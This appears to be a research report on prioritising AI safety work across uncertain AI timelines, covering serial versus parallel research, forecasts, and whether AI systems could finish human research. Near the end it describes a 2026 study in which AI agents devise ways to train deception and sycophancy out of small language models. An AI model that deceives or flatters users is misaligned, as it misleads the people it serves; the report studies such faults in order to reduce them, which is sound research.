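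Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two rows. If Taylor and MacAskill had each kept their 2027 figures in those rows for 2035, the advantage would fall from about 30% to 4% for Taylor and from about 55% to 6% for MacAskill. The break-even point would then almost disappear, and researchers could compare risk reductions directly.

There also seems to be an arithmetic error. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With the corrected product, her 2035 future is worth about 75% more than her 2045 future, instead of 93% more, and the note's range of 55–90% should be nearer 60–75%. The order of the three dates stays the same.

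Taylor's values for the future are roughly three to five times as high as MacAskill's, but the two agree fairly well on the ratios between dates. Only the ratios matter for choosing a date at which to prevent takeover. The values themselves matter a great deal when the choice is between preventing takeover and improving the future that follows, because on MacAskill's figures even a future without takeover has less than a 7% chance of being close to the best one.

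MacAskill and Taylor call the piece a rough research note and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. They had expected later arrival to be clearly better, but changed their minds after considering how much it raised the chance of a Chinese lead. They see the note's main contribution as the reminder to count the value of the future at all, a point that holds even if every number in the table is wrong.

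One reader welcomed the note and thought the community had neglected medium and long timelines, perhaps for social reasons. Delaney discussed the point about better futures but still leaned slightly towards early dates. A longer answer came two months later, in response to an essay by Ord.

### Ord's case for a portfolio

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than have short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of these experts have wide forecasts themselves. Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, gives a 1 in 5 chance that it will arrive outside the range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years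 from the time of writing.

Forecasts have not converged since then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The project moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, gave an expert median of 2050 for a more demanding standard, assuming AI meets it this century.

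Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A government minister might pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister might wait for the experts to agree, but they probably won't until AI is very close and only crude responses are still possible.

Ord recommends a portfolio approach, with different people preparing for different dates. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to hedge against early AI, since they have hardly begun. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting on early AI, not just hedging against it. They may be underrating work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or an organisation. In 2009, for example, Ord and MacAskill founded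 Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord says they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating on his own.

Work aimed at a late arrival of AI also has to suit a different world. Ord says that by 2035 China may have overtaken the West in chips, unemployment from AI may be in double digits, and the public may accept regulation that is politically impossible now. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's politics and into winning over the people currently in charge. He would also avoid statements that would discredit the field if AI took a long time to arrive.

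AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing a project too late. For people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be best about half the time after accounting for both factors. In a later interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work for early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

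A commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepted its wide forecasts but thought most people should still concentrate on early AI. The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They thought early scenarios were riskier and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. The objection they took most seriously was Forethought's argument that work on improving the future may have more leverage at later dates.

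If work for early AI carries over like this, it is partly broad research. In the early and late example, a project-year for early AI that was also half as useful for late AI as one designed for late AI would be worth 0.025 + 0.5 × 0.0075, or about 0.029. This makes little difference at first, because early AI was already well ahead. The carry-over matters more once work on early AI has accumulated. After 32.5 project-years on early AI and 27.5 on late AI, it would raise the value of the next early project-year from 0.0059 to 0.0088, so the funder should split further money less evenly.

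Another commenter doubted that the field was hedging against early AI at all. The commenter said that many people study problems other than alignment as if there were decades to solve them, and that almost none of their reports cover how those problems would get solved if AI came soon. The commenter argued that researchers should put more effort into delaying AI. Like the campaign for Plan A, that would work mainly by changing the probabilities.

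*Timelines to what?* favours early dates more strongly and tries to quantify the choice. It argues that the date when AI reaches some level of ability is the wrong thing to forecast, because the most important decisions may come years before or after it. It takes Greenblatt's estimates of when those decisions will happen, multiplies them by a rough guess at leverage, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

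| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The leverage figures come from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question, and the author admits that the figures may be totally wrong. The conclusion of the post's main example depends on them. In that example, a person is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028, raise the value of each year of work from 2029 to 2036 by 40%, and have no effect after that. On the unweighted shares, the person loses 15 points of impact and gains 0.4 × 45, or 18, so the degree is worth doing. On the weighted shares, the person loses 44 and gains about 17, so it is not worth doing.

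The two options tie if leverage before 2029 is 1.2 times what it is from 2029 to 2036, so the person doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 3. A small advantage for early work is enough to favor it, and the degree is the better choice for someone who doubts that there is any advantage. According to the post, research aimed at late AI is harder to justify than the degree, because a graduate can adapt to whatever kind of AI arrives, while researchers have to guess years in advance what it will be.

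## Research that extra people cannot hurry

Some research takes many years however many people work on it, because its steps must be done one after another. This serial research has to begin long before anyone knows what kind of AI is coming. Extra people do speed up parallel research, which can go on in many places at once.

Most projects contain both work that extra people can speed up and work that they can't. Suppose a team wants to know whether a vaccine protects people for five years. Designing the trial takes a year. Recruiting volunteers takes 40 person-years (a person-year is the work one person does in a year), so 20 recruiters need two years and 40 need one. Doctors then follow the volunteers for five years, and statisticians spend a year on the results.

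The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and its length is the shortest time in which the team can finish. Here it is nine years with 20 recruiters and eight with 40, and no number of recruiters could bring it below seven. The statisticians' software, which takes a programmer 18 months to write, is not on the critical path. With 20 recruiters, the statisticians don't need it until the end of year eight, so the programmer could start six and a half years late without delaying anyone.

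### Ord on early and late work

Toby Ord discussed the timing of research in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project in Oxford. One of his considerations favours delay, because people understand a problem better as it gets closer. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another risk was greater, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

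There are other reasons to start early. A change of direction, which Ord calls course setting, does more good the sooner it happens. People who improve their abilities early have longer to use them. Early work can also increase the amount of work done later. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement might bring in a hundred hours of later work. He concluded that people should begin by building general resources, such as money and influence, and do most of the direct research nearer the time.

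Serial depth, Ord's name for a long succession of stages, is also a reason to start some direct research early. Builders have to put up one storey of a skyscraper before they can start on the next. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of any other. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of an early start compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

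When he wrote, the median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That was 26 years away, so research that needed two years of sequential work didn't have to start soon, but research that needed 25 years would have had to start almost at once.

### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks alignment may well need chains that long. In a deliberately simple model, he supposes that aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra people can't shorten.

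If AI is 26 years away, the people working on the chains have one year to spare. Anything that brings AI forward by two years leaves them a year short, even if researchers finish all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange. Soares was arguing against people who justify advancing AI capabilities (what AI systems can do) by saying that their work advances alignment even more. He thinks they are mostly using up serial time to get parallel work done, when the serial work is the bottleneck.

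He expects long chains because he thinks the slow part is finding the right concepts. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often grows up around ideas that are subtly wrong. A new generation tends to replace them, made up of people who learned the old framework well enough to see its problems and are young enough to look for another. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that a field of any size could fit them into five years, and even 25 seems fast to him. Studying how current AI systems behave is much easier to divide among researchers, because many people can make observations at the same time.

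In the model, losing two years stops the chains from finishing in time, because AI arrives on a known date just after they would have finished. If AI were instead equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, the chains would have a 62.5% chance of finishing in time. Bringing every arrival date forward by two years would cut that to 57.5%, which is a large loss but could be worth accepting. For example, if the parallel work had an 80% chance of being finished, and giving up the two years somehow made it certain, the chance of completing everything would rise from 50% to 57.5%.

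A single project is unlikely to bring AI forward by two years. On the same assumptions, each year lost subtracts 2.5 percentage points. If finishing the chains is enough for a good outcome, a project worth as much as Project B, or 0.8 points, would break even if it brought AI forward by nearly four months. Soares acknowledges that mainstream research probably affects AI's arrival date less than this reasoning might suggest, because someone else is likely to have the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines, but if it does, it may shorten them a lot.

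One reader asked Soares for numbers of this kind, pointing out that nearly everything people do affects timelines. The reader thought the period between understanding roughly how advanced AI will work and building superintelligence was especially valuable, and guessed that each doubling of it might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Keeping existing AI systems close to the frontier of what is possible might lengthen that period, even if it made the first advanced systems arrive sooner. Someone else replied that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand it, in which case there would be no such period to lengthen.

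Another reader wondered whether capabilities research has a critical path of its own. If it does, only work on that path brings AI closer, and parallel capabilities work does little to shorten the time alignment researchers have. The reader suspected that Soares would say few serial steps remain before advanced AI. His argument depends on something like that, because he has to show that alignment is limited mostly by serial work and that capabilities research isn't.

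### A deadline 5 to 25 years away

To see how a minimum duration affects the choice of scenarios, suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 5 and 25 years from now. A funder is considering two projects. One is a chain of steps that must be done in order and takes 12 years. The other takes 60 person-years of work that people can do in parallel.

| Project | Start | People | Finish | Chance of finishing in time |
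|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-year chain | Now | Any number | Year 12 | 0.65 |
| 12-year chain | In 3 years | Any number | Year 15 | 0.50 |
| Parallel project | Now | 12 | Year 5 | 1.00 |
| Parallel project | In 3 years | 20 | Year 6 | 0.95 |
| Parallel project | In 3 years | 30 | Year 5 | 1.00 |

A larger team can make up for a late start on the parallel project. 30 people who begin in three years finish at the same time as 12 people who begin now. Adding people cannot make up for a delay to the chain, which loses 5 percentage points for each year it is put off. The growth of the field is therefore a weak reason to delay serial research.

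This changes the earlier example, in which 100 researchers did best by preparing first for AI in year 10 and then for AI in year 20. If preparing for the late date includes a 12-year chain, that plan fails, because they would start the chain in year 10 and finish in year 22. A few of them need to start the chain now. The rest can still work on the early date, since extra people wouldn't speed up the chain.

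Ord's point about nearsightedness still counts against starting now. But waiting three years cuts the chain's chance of finishing in time from 0.65 to 0.50, so waiting is worthwhile only if what people learn in those years would make the finished research at least 30% more valuable. For the parallel project, with 20 people available later, an improvement of just over 5% is enough to justify waiting.

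The chain can't affect the outcome if the deadline falls within 12 years, which has a probability of 0.35 here, so those scenarios drop out of its calculation. Early AI may be more neglected, but that doesn't help a project that can't finish before it arrives. Researchers on the chain should design their work for the conditions they expect in years 12 to 25, even if they think an earlier date is more likely.

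The chance of finishing in time depends heavily on the forecast. A 12-year chain of research begun in October 2026 would end in October 2038. If the deadline is the arrival of AI, the chain has less than a 24% chance of finishing in time under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, and roughly even odds under Ord's own median of 2038.

Soares's 25-year chains of serial research would have no chance of finishing before a deadline 5 to 25 years away. One reader therefore preferred to bet on scenarios where Soares is wrong about how much conceptual work alignment needs. Soares thinks AI will probably arrive too soon for decades of research, but he expects that people will have had more time in the scenarios where things go well.

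Extra work off the critical path may also add very little. Suppose the 12-year chain and the parallel project are two parts of one method, which is useless until both are complete. Six people finish the parallel part in ten years, two years before the chain is done. Hiring six more would finish it in five years, but the method would still not be ready until year 12, so the new hires' 30 person-years would not raise the chance of meeting the deadline.

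Someone who shortens the chain by a year raises the chance of finishing in time by 5 percentage points. A helper might do this by taking over a lead researcher's routine tasks or teaching the researcher mathematics that would take months to learn alone. Soares guesses that research partners and good support can make a leading researcher about twice as fast. At that speed, the chain would take six years. The ten-year parallel part would become the critical path, and the chance of finishing in time would rise from 0.65 to 0.75. Hiring six more people for the parallel part would now help, raising the chance to 0.95.

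Minimum durations can also bring back the all-or-nothing effects that uncertainty smoothed out earlier. If people learned that the deadline was exactly ten years away, shortening the chain to 11 years would be worth nothing, but shortening it to just under ten could decide the outcome.

Funding can have a threshold too, because a grant that covers only nine of the twelve years may produce nothing useful. Before starting a chain, a funder should find out where the money for the final years will come from.

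### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

All of this matters only if important research has long chains. Soares's main evidence that alignment research has them is that its researchers don't "stack," meaning that four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He names five researchers, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth, and says that each pursues their own direction and hardly speeds up the others. He has tried several ways to get people who could lead research to pursue one direction together, without success.

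Soares worries that each new research leader takes a new direction. He doesn't blame them, because he thinks the range of possible approaches is so wide, and good intuitions about them so rare, that this is natural. As a crude illustration, he supposes that every direction would succeed after 30 years of study. In that case, recruiting more leaders wouldn't produce a solution any sooner than 30 years after the first leader began.

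Some readers thought his standard was too high. They argued that hardly any complex project gets done four times as fast with four times as many people, and that a good researcher who tries to coordinate others should expect to fail many times before learning how. Others blamed the culture of the field. They said university researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment researchers can win attention by inventing their own version of an idea. If that is the reason, better incentives might let researchers do more of the work in parallel.

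A commenter with experience in academia guessed that any two competent researchers interested in the same general topic have between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 200 chance of sharing a way of thinking and making each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so the chance of even one good match is only about 4–20%, which helps explain why the small field Soares describes doesn't stack. But 100 researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should contain between 5 and 25 good matches. If these guesses are roughly right, a field could begin to stack as it grows, though people would still have to find their partners.

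Researchers can also help each other without working together. A newcomer can read about approaches that have already failed instead of spending time trying them. Soares allows for something like this when he says that a solution may become visible only to people who grew up with earlier failures. But this kind of help supports his view that the work is serial, because the failures have to come first.

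He gives Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of work that needed years of concentrated thought by one person. These examples don't settle the matter, and one reader had the impression that collaboration with mathematicians helped both men a great deal. Another reader suggested listing important discoveries and checking how well the distinction between serial and parallel work fits them. Such a survey could settle some of this, and it would be better evidence than examples chosen to illustrate the point.

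### Betting on several approaches at once

Researchers who can't speed one another up can still raise the chance that one of them succeeds. Suppose there are several approaches to a problem, each taking 12 years and each having an independent 0.2 chance of working. With the same deadline as before, a funder who backs one approach has a 0.65 × 0.2, or 13%, chance of a solution in time. If the funder backs five at once, the chance that at least one works is 67%, and the chance of a solution in time is 44%. The fifth approach adds about 5 percentage points.

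One of Soares's critics also argued that parallel bets shorten the wait. If the time each researcher needs is random, with an average of 30 years, and success is equally likely in any month, the first of ten researchers should succeed after an average of only three years. But this assumes that a researcher could succeed in the first month. If every approach instead needs 12 years plus a random time that averages 18, one researcher would still take 30 years on average. The first of ten would take an average of 13.8 years, and no number of researchers could bring that below 12.

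Economists studied this kind of choice long before it came up in alignment. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run in the early stages of developing a new system. He found that the case for running several was strongest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the cost of the whole system.

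In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the economist F. M. Scherer reviews a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject, in which the Air Force wants to develop a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 0.4 chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops a poor design only if it has found no good one.

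| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with an expensive, poor design. Nelson found that if each month saved is worth $1 million, building three at once is best. Scherer added the last strategy in the table, in which the Air Force builds another prototype only if the previous one was poor. This strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest.

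The aircraft takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force builds, because a good design still needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. More prototypes make the project more likely to finish in 40 months, but they can't make it finish sooner. The example also depends on finding out fairly early which designs are good. If a test could identify the promising approaches to alignment in the first two years, a funder could start many and continue only a few.

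Without an early test, a funder has less reason to try approaches one after another. In a calculation Scherer describes, each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts with 6 projects and increases to 17 in the last period, because an early success saves the cost of later attempts. But two 12-year chains, one after the other, would take 24 years. With a deadline 5 to 25 years away, the second would have only a 5% chance of finishing in time, so the funder has to run them in parallel to have much chance of a second attempt.

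The American atomic bomb programme faced a similar shortage of time. In 1942 it was supporting five methods of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the order in which the methods seemed promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the early favourite would have been risky.

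But the people choosing between those methods knew what they were trying to produce. One critic of Soares observed that his examples of serial work come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up greatly in wartime. Someone on Soares's side replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody works that out, many engineers could help. If this is right, early work by theorists is on the critical path, but early work by engineers may not be.

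### A late rush of researchers

Paul Christiano expects much of the help with alignment to come later. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that many more machine-learning researchers would work on alignment as it became clear that the problem was serious. Bergal (2019) summarises another interview in which he said that people who aren't worried yet may well become worried as human-level AI gets closer. He also told 80,000 Hours that increasing the supply of early technical research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap" compared with changing how people behave to a similar degree.

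His approach to alignment can also break up a chain. He divides the problem into training an AI system under an overseer smarter than it is, and producing such an overseer. A team can assume that others will supply the overseer and work on the training without waiting for it. If the assumption turns out to be false, the team may have to start again.

Christiano has also said that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. That would make most of Soares's 25-year chains much too long, but starting early would still help. With the deadline used above, a ten-year chain has a 0.75 chance of finishing in time if it starts now, and 0.60 if it starts three years later.

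How much a late rush of research could achieve depends on how much time is left. In the 2018 interview, Christiano thought it plausible that only about two years would pass between AI having a very significant economic effect and AI doing everything. If researchers waited for that signal, 30 of them could still complete the 60 person-years of parallel work, but they couldn't complete a chain of steps that takes longer than two years unless AI systems helped to shorten it. Christiano wanted people to start earlier, partly because early work would show how hard the problem is and whether governments needed to respond drastically.

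Newcomers also take up other people's time. Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the new ones, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190.

The law describes projects that are already late, when newcomers have little time to make up for the work lost to training them. It is less of a problem for a long project that starts with a large team. Suppose training takes up half a person-year for each of the 20 people who start the parallel project three years from now. The total work then rises from 60 to 70 person-years, and the chance of finishing in time falls only from 0.95 to 0.925.

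Measured returns to research are a stronger reason to doubt that a late rush would work. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to the resources spent on producing it. If research were perfectly parallel, doubling the resources would double the output, and the estimate would be 1. The average was about 0.2, so doubling the resources raises output by only about 15%. At that rate, producing a given amount of knowledge in half the time would take 32 times the resources.

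At that rate, delay would badly hurt even the parallel project. If 12 people need five years, 20 people would need about four and a half years instead of three. Starting three years late would then cut the chance of finishing in time by 13 percentage points, from 1.00 to 0.87, compared with 15 points for the chain.

That is probably too pessimistic for a project of well-defined tasks. The estimates come from research on economic growth and cover knowledge production in general. They varied widely and tended to be higher when studies measured resources by the number of researchers. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not represent everything researchers found.

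A low figure doesn't show that research is serial, either. It may instead reflect people duplicating one another's work, which is what "stepping on toes" in the title refers to. Better coordination could reduce that duplication, but it can't remove a step that has to wait for an earlier one.

Neves and Sequeira (2018) provide more direct evidence that research builds on what came before. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, they found that, on average, 10% more existing knowledge brings nearly 10% more new knowledge. Early research can therefore make later research more productive, but this average doesn't measure how long any particular chain of research must take. A funder could learn more about that by asking a project's researchers which steps they could start tomorrow with twice as many people.

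## Leaving research for later people and AI systems to finish

The 12-year chain, which this report has so far treated as worthless if the deadline falls in year 11, may still be useful because someone else may be able to finish the work. If AI systems become good researchers before the deadline, they may finish it much faster than the people who began it.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, defends alignment research that people would need decades to make practical, on the grounds that AI systems could finish it sooner. Its main example is theory about how agents reason and make decisions. If AI systems start doing alignment research in a few years, people will have to tell them what to study, and can include an unfinished theory in the instructions. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about which directions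 are worth pursuing. Much of the value comes from scenarios where AI arrives before people could have finished the work themselves, so the argument holds even if AI is unlikely to arrive late.

### Faster thinking and more copies

Suppose researchers have finished the first four years of the chain when AI systems become able to take it over. If the systems do every step four times as fast, the remaining eight years of work take two. But if a quarter of each step's time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, the work takes three and a half years, two for the experiments and one and a half for everything else. Faster thinking could shorten only the year and a half, so the total can't fall below two years.

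This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude writes code so quickly that the people reviewing it have become the bottleneck.

A thousand copies of an AI system, each working at human speed, would still need eight years to finish the chain. They could do the 60 person-years of parallel work in about three weeks, if it divides that finely, and could try many approaches at once. But they can shorten a chain only where people can list the possible results of a step in advance. If an experiment has three possible results, three teams can each prepare the next step for one of them. That doesn't work when the missing result is a concept nobody has thought of, which is the kind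 of step Soares expects to be slow.

The value of the first four years depends on the speed and the experiments. In the table below, the time between AI systems taking over the research and the deadline is equally likely to be anything from zero to five years.

| Thinking speed | Share of each step that is slow experiment | Chance of finishing from scratch | Chance with four years done | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
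| 4 times human | None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 times human | A quarter | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 times human | None | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 20 times human | A quarter | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

If AI systems think 20 times as fast as people, four years of pure thought by people now would save those systems about ten weeks, while four years of work that includes slow experiments would save them more than a year. So someone who expects very fast AI researchers has more reason to start slow experiments now than to get ahead on theory. A commenter on the 2025 post made this point about research on ageing, much of which consists of following slow processes for decades. If people collect more data now, AI systems will have less to wait for.

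### Who decides what AI systems work on

AI systems will finish research only if somebody assigns it to them or they choose it themselves. Another commenter warned that if an AI company's leaders don't respect a research direction, the company's systems probably won't pursue it, and the early work will be wasted. The commenter advised researchers with long projects to put much of their effort into making those projects credible, to try to become experts whom companies hire to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and to delay engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap.

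Someone replied that company leaders hardly matter, because no company keeps a large lead for long and outsiders can do whatever research they like if at least one company sells access to a nearly up-to-date model. Others doubted that this would last. The companies own the computing power and may keep more of it for themselves once automated research becomes productive. They might also stop selling their best models, because hackers could do too much damage with them or because using them in-house would make more money. If AI progress is fast enough by then, even a 90-day lead could leave outsiders with much weaker systems.

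Events in 2026 give the doubters some support. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) report that they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model could do in frontier AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI systems were driving. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so these shares don't directly measure its effort on safety. Long theoretical projects would also have to compete with other safety work for this computing power.

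A funder can allow for this by multiplying the gain from a head start by the chance that someone assigns AI systems to continue the work. If that chance is 1 in 4, the gain in the first row of the table falls from 20 percentage points to 5.

A third commenter thought that early AI makes long-term theory about a tenth as useful, because researchers could spend the same hours on more urgent work, such as monitoring existing systems. The commenter also suspected theorists of liking the argument because it lets them carry on as before, and worried that a flawed theory could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. The last worry is hard to dismiss, because Kirgis and colleagues describe language models' failure to question a request's premise as a well-known weakness. An AI system might therefore spend a long time developing a bad idea because its instructions told it to.

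### Postponing questions until AI can help

Cotton-Barratt and a colleague start from the same expectation but give nearly the opposite advice about AI strategy, which is research on how people should prepare for advanced AI. They argue that if AI systems will soon make it possible to do far more of this research than people can do now, working now on questions that can wait adds almost nothing. They therefore advise people to concentrate on decisions that someone has to make before that help arrives. They picture this early period ending a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. They guess that it will last about five years, but say it could last anywhere from a year and a half to 15 years.

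People who take this approach would assume that any question about later stages can wait unless there is a particular reason to think it can't. They would postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligent AI, dividing resources in space, and designing legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents. They would keep studying which dangers might come early, which early choices will be hard to reverse, and how to make early AI systems useful for research. Even a question that can wait should often get a brief first analysis, in case they are wrong about the timing.

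They also make an exception that brings them closer to the 2025 post. AI systems may learn to do research with existing concepts before they can devise good new ones, so work on basic concepts could stay useful for longer. Some questions about the distant future, such as how beings with very different abilities can live together, may require new theory and so much serial time that people have to start now. One reader was sceptical of this work because it seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

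Readers raised two other reasons for not postponing everything. First, doing some of the work on a question teaches people what a good answer looks like, which should help them hand the question over to AI systems later, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do. Second, some preparations, such as systems for monitoring and defending against new diseases, may have unavoidable delays, whereas strategy is almost entirely thinking. Putting off those preparations is riskier, especially if events move fast later.

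### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on later help

Ord replied that the argument would work if people knew that the help was coming, but they usually don't. He supposed a 50% chance that others will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will do no appreciable extra work. With logarithmic returns, a project-year done now is worth about a hundredth of its usual value in the first case, and its full value in the second:

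0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505

So a 50% chance of abundant later work roughly halves the value of work now. A 90% chance cuts it roughly tenfold, to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

Ord thought that halving a project's value would often leave a person's choice unchanged, because the best project in one area is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another. Later help should therefore count as one factor in choosing a question, but shouldn't rule it out.

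Ord also worked out how much total work people should do on such questions. Let q be the chance of abundant later help and x the total work people do now. If we ignore the tiny value of present work when the help arrives, the value of one more project-year is proportional to (1 − q)/x. For an equally important question with no prospect of help, the value on the same scale is 1/y, where y is the total work on that question. The two values are equal when x = (1 − q)y. If people should do 100 project-years on the question with no prospect of help, they should do 50 on one with a 50% chance of it and 10 on one with a 90% chance. He pointed out that this is more than the small hedge Cotton-Barratt and his colleague had suggested.

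Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right way to think about the problem. If a project matters only when the help fails to arrive, he argued, people should assume that it won't arrive and ask how much leverage they have in that case. He expected things to go significantly worse without timely help, but that doesn't show whether research would achieve more or less. He was unsure whether people have more leverage with timely help or without it, and considered that question more important than the size of the discount. He added that people may be able to make timely help more likely.

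His point can change the answer a lot. Ord's figure of one half assumes that if the help doesn't arrive, a project is worth as much as it would have been if no help were expected. If it is worth only a third as much, because AI progress in those scenarios is happening inside a company that ignores outside research, the project keeps about a sixth of its value instead of half. If it is worth twice as much, because hardly anyone else is working on the question, there is no discount.

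They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that the help will come. Cotton-Barratt thought that more than 90% confidence was often reasonable, just as people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone went to the moon. Ord thought few questions would reach 90%. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best systems, or might need the analysis early enough to persuade others. AI might also become good at engineering well before conceptual or philosophical work. The disagreement matters because moving from 90% to 99% confidence would cut the value of present work by a further factor of more than five.

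Ord agreed that conditioning is technically correct. He found it easy when designing a project, since a researcher can work as if no AI advice will arrive, but harder when choosing between projects. He and Cotton-Barratt both thought that making timely AI help more likely could be important, and both would do some work now on questions that AI systems may later answer. Cotton-Barratt wanted to commit part of the field's effort, but not all of it, to the assumption that help will arrive.

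The calculation treats later labour as a substitute for present labour. This is reasonable for a question that many people or AI systems can work on at once, but much less so for the 12-year chain. If the hundredfold increase consists of extra copies, the last eight years of the chain still take eight years. A funder should therefore discount long serial projects less than Ord's figures suggest, unless AI systems are also likely to think much faster than people.

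### What AI systems could do in research in 2026

AI systems have made the most progress on research where a computer can quickly score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, and tested them. Each test took about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

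The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers' ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

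In another part of the experiment, which bears directly on the 2025 post, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a partly developed human idea may be of little use to AI systems that can test hundreds of their own. But both groups had read the same survey of human research. In a separate comparison on sycophancy, agents with such a survey closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score, while agents without one closed 21%. That comparison used a single run of each kind, so it is only suggestive.

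Long conceptual work can't be checked with a half-hour test. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only when an AI system works for days, because each experiment would take much longer, a delay that faster thinking wouldn't remove.

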